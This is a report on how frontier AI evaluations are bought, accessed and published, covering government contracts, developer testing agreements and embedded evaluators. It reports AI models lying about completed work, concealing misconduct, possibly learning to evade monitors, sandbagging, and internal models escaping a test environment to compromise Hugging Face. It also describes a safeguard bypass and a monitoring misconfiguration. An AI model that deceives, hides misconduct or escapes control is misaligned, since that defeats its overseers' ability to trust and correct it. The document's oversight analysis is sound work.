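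Suppose the partners want to know whether a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. In a workshop, they and the AI Office would divide the scenario into stages and estimate where a model's advice would matter most. They might conclude that practical laboratory problems stop most untrained people. The threshold could then be that a model solves these problems as well as a trained specialist does.

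SecureBio will integrate its existing Virology Capabilities Test, which covers part of this, into the Commission's framework. It will also write custom evaluations for scenarios that existing ones miss, and have human experts take the tests, because the AI Office needs their scores to tell whether a model has reached the threshold. The standard procedure would specify details such as how many attempts the model gets and which tools it can use, so that two officials testing the same model would get similar results.

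If a model came close to the threshold, the office could request an uplift study, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help, another attempts it without, and researchers compare their success. An uplift study costs much more than a question set but comes closer to measuring the actual danger.

At the end of the three years, the Commission should have tests it can run itself, along with the scenarios and thresholds needed to interpret them. It has good reason to keep the new tools private, since a developer that saw the questions could train its model to do badly on just those. But secrecy prevents other scientists from checking the tests, and it probably stops the suppliers from selling the same tools to anyone else.

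### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

SecureBio's earlier award from CAISI was also for biological evaluations, but SecureBio does not state the amount or date, so the award cannot be compared with European prices. SecureBio's wording suggests that it was a procurement contract. US agencies can also use a cooperative agreement, under which the agency funds a project and takes a substantial part in the work, so the agency and the recipient share more of the question and the results.

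### The AI Assurance Innovation Fund

The UK government's £11 million fund is meant for new ways of assuring highly capable AI. OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) lists research, pilot projects, prototypes and new assurance methods as eligible work, with a focus on the eight sectors in the government's industrial strategy. The UK government promised to open the first round in spring 2026. techUK's *One year on* (2026) describes a discussion planned for a September 28 event about what the fund should prioritize "as it opens for applications", so the first round was apparently delayed by several months.

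By then, one recipient may have taken nearly all the money. In January 2026 the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national measurement institute. *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) reported that the government would invest £10.5 million and described the centre as a central pillar of the fund. NPL calls it a cornerstone, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means* treats it as part of the £11 million. If the whole £10.5 million came from the fund, only £500,000 would remain for other recipients.

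The notice for NPL's contract, DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), does not mention the fund. With VAT, the contract is worth £12.6 million, more than the fund's announced size, so DSIT may have found extra money or used another budget. The contract is the only known award connected with the fund, and companies hoping to apply would need to know how much is left.

DSIT chose NPL without competition, again saying that no reasonable alternative existed. From April 2026 to March 2030, it is paying NPL about £2.6 million a year to research good practice in evaluation, help companies develop and validate assurance products, and share knowledge across the sector. The published targets are undemanding for that sum. NPL must produce at least three research outputs a year, and at least three joint research projects or industry events in total. The targets count activity, so meeting them would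 not show whether AI tests had become more accurate.

NPL opened a call for evidence in September 2026, with a deadline of October 9 (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). It asked suppliers, developers, and organizations that buy or use AI what they cannot currently test and where public support would help. So DSIT set the broad subject, and NPL will choose the specific problems after consulting companies that might later use its methods.

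### Defense and security

Armed forces and security agencies have strong reasons to buy assurance. An error can have very serious consequences, and officials need a way to check AI companies' claims about their products. Karner and colleagues also found that government policy requires some of this checking, and that organizations want the operational advantage of AI that works. Third parties can provide skills these organizations lack, an independent test, and sometimes a lower price.

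Suppliers still find this a difficult market. Karner and colleagues describe cultural barriers and reluctance to share information, and their interviewees also reported slow purchasing and short-term funding. The researchers recommend that buyers specify the requirements of their sector and that Britain create certification schemes for suppliers. Clear requirements would especially help small companies, which could then develop a test with some confidence that more than one agency would want it.

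The size of this demand is hard to establish from public records. A defense ministry can buy AI testing as a small part of a large equipment or trials contract, and it may keep other contracts secret. Civilian budgets also fund some security work, such as the UK institute's contracts on cyberattacks and chemical weapons, which belong to DSIT.

### Governments as first customers and as competitors

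The UK institute set out to create suppliers as well as use them. Intelapp's *AI Strategic Business Partner* quotes the institute's aim to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", partly by contracting a series of partners to develop evaluations for frontier models. Before 2024, few companies sold such tests, and investors would have had little evidence that anyone would pay for them.

Pattern Labs is the best example of a supplier that started this way. Its two contracts in the table were worth about £750,000, and it was still in stealth mode when it won the second. Government work probably gave the company, now called Irregular, useful experience and a respectable reference before it raised $80 million. But its work for developers may have mattered more to investors, and we can't tell from the order of events alone.

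Most of these contracts did not provide reliable income. Pattern Labs' first contract lasted under three months even after its extension, and its second was for six months. A company can't easily hire permanent staff on contracts this short. The European contracts last three years but pay little per partner. Philanthropic funders have committed $71 million to METR, several times the combined value of all ten British awards.

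Governments can also take work away from private evaluators. The UK institute and CAISI test frontier models themselves and do not charge developers. A developer that gets a test from a government institute, which may know classified details of a threat, has less reason to pay a company for a similar one. Institutes also compete with private evaluators for the same few experts.

So far, free testing has not removed the demand for private work. For instance, OpenAI had SecureBio test GPT-5.5 on biology even though the UK institute also tested the model. OpenAI might have bought more private testing if the institute had not existed, but the institute's red team worked on a different problem, the model's cyber safeguards.

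Standard benchmarks are the products most at risk, because once the institute has paid for a set of automated biology questions, it can run them on every new model at little extra cost. If it owns the questions, it may use them dozens of times while paying the supplier only once. SecureBio is in a stronger position because it can license its virology test to developers and also use it in the European project. A small evaluator could gain more from keeping the rights to its tests than from a larger fee.

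Public money for free tools has a similar effect. The open benchmarks that Innovate UK requires will save evaluators the cost of building their own, but nobody will be able to charge much for them. NPL is more likely to help private firms than to replace them, because its contract pays it to support their products. Even so, NPL's £10.5 million is more than the combined value of the ten AI Security Institute contracts, and it goes to a government-owned laboratory.

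Government purchases have probably helped frontier evaluators more than free government testing has hurt them. The institutes still depend on outsiders for specialist questions, attacks and expert graders, though that dependence could lessen as they build their own staff and collections of tests.

The EU now faces the same choice between building and buying. In July 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced that it would help establish an EU evaluation capacity to strengthen third-party assessment of AI. In a press release, the Commission promised a dedicated call to foster homegrown expertise (European Commission, 2026). If the money goes to existing evaluators, they will gain a second large European customer. A new public body would probably buy from them at first and might later do much of the testing itself.

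## What do developers' pre-deployment testing agreements pay for?

Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of an AI model before its public release. When developers pay for it, they pay for specialists' time and the cost of running the model. They get test results, criticism of their methods or expert opinion. The evaluator has no say in whether the developer releases the model. Some of the best-known testing is unpaid, because METR declines payment and government institutes work under agreements that give them only access.

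According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), a developer's own staff assess what a model can do and whether its safeguards are good enough. The developer may then want outsiders to confirm those conclusions, try different methods or supply missing expertise. The Forum recommends outside assessment "where appropriate", which leaves the decision with the developer.

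### From GPT-4 to the government agreements

In early 2023 OpenAI gave unreleased versions of GPT-4 to ARC Evals, the group that became METR, to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. OpenAI did not let the group fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples). ARC Evals found the versions it tested ineffective at the task, but it never had access to the final version, which OpenAI acknowledged had improvements relevant to the test. The group also tested Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of that year. Beth Barnes wrote in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations* that the group started this early because AI systems, though not yet capable enough to be very dangerous, could quickly become so.

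Outside testing took time to become routine. By 2024, public information suggested that METR had received no special access to a new model since Claude 2, and that other evaluators had received little. Google DeepMind, a partial exception, gave the UK institute limited early access to a model and paid unnamed groups to test a February 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro for several weeks. Staff time was probably a bigger obstacle than money. Anthropic said working with METR had required significant scientific and engineering support from its own staff, who are scarce in a fast-growing company.

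Governments then negotiated access for themselves. The British government had announced that developers would let its institute test models before release, but the public statement from its November 2023 summit on AI safety contained no specific commitment. The American agreements were more specific. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced in August 2024 that Anthropic and OpenAI would give the US institute, since renamed CAISI, access to major new models before and after release. The institute planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

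CAISI extended the arrangement to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to MeriTalk, it had also renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on models not yet released. Developers often gave CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments.

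### Testing that developers buy and testing they permit

A developer that buys a test chooses the supplier, agrees on the scope and can set confidentiality and ownership terms in the contract. It gives up some of that control when it permits a government test. CAISI, for example, brings in experts from across government to investigate national security risks. NIST's announcements mention no payment in either direction, though the developer still bears the cost of providing the model and answering questions.

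METR's unpaid work with developers falls between the two. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations it did in partnership with OpenAI in June 2026 and Anthropic in September. METR conducts these evaluations partly to try out arrangements for third-party evaluators.

All three kinds of testing require the developer's permission, and some developers permit more than others. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight companies, relying partly on the companies' own survey answers. It found no mention of outside testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and the other five companies differed widely.

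| Developer and model | Outside testers | Longest access before release | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine named organizations | 2 to 3 weeks | After OpenAI's review; no approval needed for independent tests of the released model |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute and Apollo Research | About 1 week | After Anthropic's review and possible redaction |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unnamed | 3 to 5 weeks | Google's staff write the reports |
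| xAI, Grok 4 | Unnamed | More than 5 weeks | After xAI's review and possible redaction |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government research academy | Not given | No approval needed after release |

Google DeepMind pays its outside evaluators for their time. The evaluators choose their own methods, but they give their data and analyses to Google, whose experts rate how serious the problems they found are. Google's report tells customers what Google concluded from this work, but not who the evaluators were.

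Outside testing is still a small part of what developers report. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards, and traced 519 evaluations to the organizations behind them. Developers had done 68% themselves. The other 166 or so came to about two per system card. The same few outside organizations appeared repeatedly across developers, and some received money from developers they helped evaluate.

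### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI has published more about its terms than other developers have about theirs. Its November 2025 account describes three kinds of work, each of which gives the buyer something different.

In an independent evaluation, the outside team uses its own methods and reaches its own conclusion about one ability or risk. For GPT-5, OpenAI commissioned or arranged tests of long autonomous work, scheming, planning of laboratory experiments, and hacking. It gave the evaluators early versions of the model and some of its own test results. Biology and cybersecurity teams could test with safeguards on and off, so they could distinguish a lack of ability from a refusal. Several teams also saw the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers, which can reveal sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test.

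In the methodology review of gpt-oss, outside assessors examined OpenAI's experiments on how dangerous the model could become if someone fine-tuned it for biological or cyber attacks. OpenAI ran the experiments itself and spent several weeks sharing its methods and detailed results with the assessors. They suggested changes, some of which OpenAI made before finishing the experiments. OpenAI recorded which suggestions it adopted and explained why it rejected the rest. This review is better documented than most outside testing, though the assessors were judging evidence that OpenAI had produced.

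For expert probing, OpenAI asked biologists to work through their own scenarios with versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 trained to answer any request, however harmful. The biologists scored the models' help and commented on how useful it was at each step. Their scores are harder to reproduce than a benchmark result, but experts can notice impractical or unexpectedly good advice that a fixed set of questions would miss.

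OpenAI offers every assessor money or model credit but does not publish the amounts. Credit matters because frontier tests use a lot of computing power. The UK institute let GPT-5.5 use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models process, in each attempt at a simulated network attack. Ten attempts at one simulation could use a billion tokens, which would cost $5,000 at an illustrative price of $5 per million. An evaluator that could afford only a tenth as many tokens might badly underestimate the model. OpenAI cites tests by the UK institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and scores were still rising at the higher limit.

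Some assessors decline payment on principle, and OpenAI promises the others that their payment never depends on the results. This rules out a bonus for a reassuring report, although an evaluator may still hope to be hired again.

### What the contracts let evaluators keep and publish

OpenAI has also published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. The excerpts come from more than one contract and differ in places, but they show how much control OpenAI keeps.

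Ownership of the work varies. OpenAI's contract lets the evaluator use the results, which the contract calls "work product", for non-commercial research and education. The evaluator either retains this right or receives it through a license from OpenAI, and a license would make sense only if OpenAI owned the material. An evaluator that writes a new hacking test during a project may therefore be unable to sell it to Anthropic afterward. It is better off arriving with a finished test, since information it already held does not count as confidential.

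The contract's very broad definition of confidential information covers the work product, the terms of the agreement, unreleased models and their outputs, and anything the supplier learns about OpenAI's business, products or technology. The supplier can use this information only to do the job for OpenAI, except where the contract allows publication.

The supplier must submit any research based on the work product to OpenAI and get written approval before publishing it. OpenAI describes this review as a check for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the published clause doesn't limit the grounds on which OpenAI can refuse. Another excerpt, apparently from an agreement with researchers, lets them publish non-commercial research without approval if the results come from a publicly available version of the technology. Its confidentiality duties generally end after two years, except for trade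 secrets.

The difference between released and unreleased versions could greatly affect what the public learns. Suppose an evaluator finds an early version of a model lying about its work, and OpenAI retrains the model before release. The evaluator can test the public version and report that it behaves well, but needs OpenAI's permission to describe the original problem because the unreleased version's outputs remain confidential. Readers might never learn that the problem existed or that outside testing led to a fix.

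OpenAI has used these powers less restrictively than the wording allows. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published reports on its models after review. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 also includes unflattering results, such as Apollo's finding that the model lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29% of trials, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. Even so, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what goes into its system cards. Evaluators check the summaries of their findings for accuracy, but readers need a separate report for the full argument.

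Confidentiality also protects evaluators, whose private tests lose their value if a developer keeps the questions. OpenAI offers not to retain evaluators' data where technically feasible. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have similar arrangements.

### How access, information and time limit the findings

An evaluator can fail to find a dangerous ability because the model lacks it or because the test was too weak to bring it out, which is a false negative. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains how better access makes false negatives less likely. It treats model access, information about the model, and time separately, because more of one does not make up for a lack of another.

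Most outside evaluators get black-box access, which means they can only send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds some control, such as fine-tuning, or some internal information, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. White-box access lets evaluators inspect and change the model's internal calculations.

Those probabilities can make a test much more sensitive. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer 1% of the time. An evaluator who asks the question 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37), and would need about 300 attempts to bring the chance below 5%. An evaluator who can see the probabilities could detect the answer in a single attempt. Long answers are harder to analyze this way, because the model can word the same dangerous advice in many ways.

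A model may know how to do something harmful but refuse. Fine-tuning can remove the refusal, which lets evaluators test the underlying ability. In research on openly available models, white-box methods have uncovered behavior that ordinary questioning missed, but Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators using them on a closed commercial model.

Information from the developer helps evaluators decide what to test and how to interpret the results. A list of the dangerous subjects in the training data suggests which abilities to examine, and details of the safeguards help testers find weak points. The developer's own results are useful too. OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This assurance was of some use, but with the full internal reports METR could have checked the claim itself.

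Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions with fewer safeguards and the chain of thought | Mostly summaries | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and safeguard responses | Adds detailed test methods and model settings | At least 20 business days | Large gains in capability |
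| AL3 | Adds full access to internal calculations and safeguards | Adds full internal reports and details of training data | More than 20 business days | Exceptional gains, or releases that depend on the result |

The 20 days come from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access without fully defining it. The researchers based the three levels on their own interpretation of the code, and they acknowledge that others could read it differently. They also relied on public information about current access, which may be incomplete. For example, they found no developer that had given evaluators more than 20 business days, but xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had given more than five weeks. Outsiders can't easily check this claim because xAI did not name the evaluators.

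Testing often falls short of even the lowest level. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for only six weekdays. In that time, an evaluator can mostly just run tests it has already built, with little time to repeat a failed run or design a new test to follow up an odd result. Even with the content filters off, the model refused so often that the results of one set of practical tasks were hard to interpret. CAISI received a version trained to refuse less. SecureBio would probably have learned more from that version, perhaps even without extra days.

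Developers have some good reasons for limiting access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or instructions for defeating safeguards, and token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design. The developer's staff also have to set up and supervise the work. If testing takes a month, the developer may change the model so much in that time that the results no longer describe what it releases. Charnock and colleagues think that existing precautions, such as confidentiality agreements and access through the developer's own servers, make AL2 clearly achievable. Developers can also give evaluators more access by placing them inside the company.

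OpenAI now gives evaluators specific advice on getting the best performance from its models. It also asks those testing capabilities to run at least one baseline through Codex, its coding agent, because a stripped-down setup can make a model look less capable. This help is useful, but it lets the developer influence the test conditions. Evaluators can limit that influence by also running their own setups and reporting both sets of results.

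### The safeguards of GPT-5.5

The UK institute was unable to check the final version of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before OpenAI released the model in April 2026. The institute's experts had bypassed an earlier version with an attack that took them six hours to develop. OpenAI was relying partly on safeguards to keep the model's cyber abilities from the general public. In the institute's tests, the model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours.

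OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards and gave the institute a new version to test. According to OpenAI's system card, a configuration problem in that version prevented the institute from verifying the final setup. OpenAI released the model anyway. It reported that the final setup blocked every serious bypass that other outside testers had found and verified.

This is evidence that OpenAI fixed known weaknesses. It is weaker evidence of how long the new safeguards would withstand a fresh attack by the team that had beaten the old ones, which only another round of testing could have shown. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had to rely on OpenAI's word. It also acknowledged that the revised safeguards might well work and that OpenAI had other protections, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts.

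There was a similar case with GPT-4, whose final version ARC Evals never tested. By 2026 evaluators had more access and better methods, and OpenAI disclosed the gap in its system card. But the consequences of a mistake were much greater, and OpenAI still had no obligation to wait for the institute's conclusions.

### Whether developers act on the findings

A test can improve safety only if someone responds to its results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looked for public evidence that developers had done so. A team led by Stephen Casper collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contain 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

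The team classified 211 of these as adverse, meaning they came from tests of an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a credible danger under developers' own safety policies. Of the 211, 179 met the team's criteria for significant risk. The team then searched for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and credited the finding that prompted it.

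The team found no such response to 154 of the 179 significant findings (86%). It also found that governments had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in policy, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

The 86% figure measures public evidence, so it probably overstates how often developers did nothing. A company might fix a weakness without disclosing it because a public description would help attackers, or because it doesn't want to advertise the weakness. Two evaluators might also report the same problem, leaving the company unsure whom to credit. Even the GPT-5.5 system card, which clearly links the changes in its safeguards to the UK institute's attack, describes them only as "several updates", and researchers could reasonably disagree about whether that is specific enough.

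The Belfer sample also covers much more than the agreements described above. It includes academic studies that developers neither commissioned nor helped with, and a company may take more notice of a test it arranged itself. But developers can keep embarrassing pre-release findings private, and the sample could not include those. The share of paid tests that lead to changes could therefore be higher or lower than the public record suggests.

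Still, the result is a serious problem for developers that cite outside testing as a reason to trust them. They could document more of their responses without helping attackers much, as OpenAI did for the methodology review of gpt-oss. The Belfer team compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. Developers could write some of these into their testing agreements now. For example, a clause guaranteeing a retest before release would have required OpenAI to give the UK institute a working version of GPT-5.5's final safeguards before releasing the model to the public.

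## How did placing evaluators inside AI companies change the market?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." The evaluators would check whether the developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the passage, in which Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside bank employees. Amodei committed Anthropic to the plan without waiting for its competitors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on September 12.

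By mid-November, Anthropic and OpenAI had named five organizations to work inside them: Accenture, METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Accenture, a global consultancy, and Anthropic expect to invest far more than anything evaluators had raised before. Most of that money is still only planned, and the work under way is small. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI each have six people.

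### What an embedded evaluator can see

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works within a developer with access close to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares this access with that of the developer's own risk assessors or its senior alignment researchers, who study whether models pursue the aims their developers intend. This access covers computer systems, documents and people, and the evaluator usually works from the developer's offices.

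METR had much less access than this when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI let METR send requests to the final version of the model and to a version without guardrails, read the full chain of thought, and see answers to a questionnaire about the company's practices. METR (2026) estimated that the model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about 11 hours. If cheating counted as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours, and METR considered neither number reliable.

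OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved and tried to conceal it. METR found this partly reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed. But if the next model misbehaves less often, training may have improved its conduct or may have taught it to avoid the company's monitors. METR concluded that an ordinary pre-deployment test of the finished model cannot distinguish between these explanations. An embedded evaluator could examine earlier versions of the model, find the point in training at which the misconduct disappeared, and check whether OpenAI had penalized the model for writing down its intentions.

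Testing a finished model can also come too late. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo also points out that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

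Two short trials preceded Amodei's proposal. In March 2026, during three weeks of attacks on Anthropic's internal monitoring, METR's evaluator found that changing a single setting made the system mislabel traffic from Anthropic's AI agents, so the monitors were much less likely to examine it. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR thought an outsider without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would have found this flaw very hard to spot.

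The second trial was at OpenAI in July and August, when METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research spent six days on site investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could ask how OpenAI had compiled its data and request more records, but they could not question the model involved. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Developers have a security reason to prefer on-site access. A remote evaluator needs passwords or other credentials that someone could steal, while an evaluator on site can use the company's own computers in a locked room. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that on-site access also creates a risk, since evaluators may overhear conversations or see work unrelated to their assessment.

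Bank supervision offers precedents for handling these problems. The European Central Bank's inspectors work in lockable offices with read-only access to a bank's systems, and certain senior American examiners cannot take paid work from a bank for a year after examining it. The comparison is weaker on authority, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any power METR has over it. A bank supervisor also isn't trying to keep the bank as a customer, as a commercial evaluator may be.

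### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on September 18, 2026. The work is led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, a British company that the UK institute had earlier hired to study threats to safeguards. Faculty evaluates and red-teams models, assesses their alignment and tests their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says that embedded evaluators in general should be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. Many details were unsettled at the time, including how evaluators should report their findings. The partnership is not exclusive, and Anthropic has since added other evaluators.

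Anthropic funds Accenture's evaluation directly, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Accenture is also a major Anthropic customer, with the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The two companies therefore buy from each other, and Accenture's staff know the product well from their ordinary work.

Anthropic and Accenture each "expect" to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Because these statements are public, a company that spent less would have to explain why, but they are not contracts for $1 billion of services. The money could go toward hiring, training, software or computing power, and Anthropic could spend some of its share on evaluators other than Accenture. Accenture is investing its share in a business whose services it may hope to sell to other developers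 and to governments.

Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) adds the two sums in its headline, so the total could count some money twice. If Anthropic paid Accenture $50 million and Accenture spent it on hiring evaluators, both could reasonably call that $50 million an investment in capacity. The announcement is better read as two overlapping plans, each worth about $200 million a year if the companies spread the spending evenly.

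### Anthropic, METR and SecureBio

On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a six-person team from METR. The team has company equipment and a workspace. It can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*.

METR's donors almost certainly pay for the team, because METR accepts no money from AI companies. Anthropic provides equipment and workspace, and its staff spend time answering questions. Accenture also works inside Anthropic as an evaluator, but Anthropic pays it for the work.

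Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants evaluators to read material too sensitive to publish and share their conclusions with the public. Anthropic wants evaluators with expertise in testing frontier models, and thinks they should hold no equity in the company they examine.

METR decides what to conclude, and *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's findings. However, Anthropic can require METR to remove sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

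METR published a first report on November 5, three weeks after the announcement. It assessed how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which nobody could determine by testing a finished model. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states the evaluators' main conclusions about risk but discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. The report still prompted concern among researchers and calls for new regulation.

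SecureBio's role is less clear because Anthropic's announcement names it as another evaluator but uses the phrase "employee-like access" only for METR. SecureBio's specialty suggests that it tests models for biological risks, as it did for OpenAI. SecureBio charges only some developers, so its involvement does not show who pays for the work. Anthropic was also in early discussions with several more organizations, including Hugging Face.

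### OpenAI and its four assessors

OpenAI took longer to go from promise to agreement. On September 22 it published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that one principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before assessors publish them. On November 16 OpenAI named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for matters such as secure workspaces, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

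OpenAI gives each assessor what it considers necessary for that assessment. This can include versions of a model saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the researchers responsible. The first projects focus on models during training and internal use.

Apollo Research has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages a model to undermine its developers' control, whether tests can bring out such behavior, whether the behavior occurs in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable.

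Under a further condition described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo might verify this from system logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm the statement, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions.

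**Goodfire** specializes in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its researchers will use Goodfire's software to monitor and debug OpenAI's training runs. Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and the arrangement as described fits technical consulting better than an independent assessment for the public.

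METR will look for misconduct in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR can choose its own priorities within the agreed access. It will sample versions of the model from different stages of the run, records of the model's behavior, and the output of OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI and METR have provisionally agreed on another test of the monitors themselves.

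Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behavior, starting in early December. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI approves the individual staff members and decides on requests for more access. Transluce can disclose which requests OpenAI refused.

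Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees OpenAI on behalf of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's and hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027.

Altman had promised more than this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argued that interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators are missing. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve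 OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The criticism seems fair of the first phase. Even so, these assessors will see much more than METR saw of GPT-5.6 Sol in June.

### The terms compared

| | Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four assessors |
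|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | September 18, 2026 | October 15, 2026 | November 16, 2026 |
| Length | Five-year plan to build capacity | Ongoing | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |
| Access | Meant to be comparable to an employee's | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Set separately for each assessment |
| Work | Model tests, red-teaming, alignment and safeguards | Risk assessments | Alignment and safeguards in training and internal use |
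| Payer | Anthropic | METR's donors, with equipment and workspace from Anthropic | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI pays for Transluce's computing |
| Publication | Reporting arrangements unsettled at the announcement | METR publishes; Anthropic can redact but not veto | Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce plan to publish; OpenAI can seek redactions from Apollo and Transluce |

Apollo and Goodfire are companies, and OpenAI's standing offer to pay outside assessors presumably covers them. METR's work at Anthropic lasts as long as it does because Amodei promised ongoing access, which Anthropic did voluntarily.

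### Standards that evaluators have asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, has endorsed embedded assessments in an open letter and set out minimum conditions for making them credible. It also publishes AEF-1, a standard for the minimum conditions under which evaluators should operate. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the terms of its work at OpenAI, so that readers of the final report can see what limited its findings. If several evaluators described their terms in the same way, readers could easily compare a six-week review with restricted access to a longer one with full access.

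Charnock and colleagues recommend more demanding terms:

- Assessments should run continuously and cover at least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the restrictions on those agents, and the alignment of models.
- Evaluators should get any information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason to refuse.
- They should publish detailed reports at least every three months and indicate whether redactions affected their conclusions.
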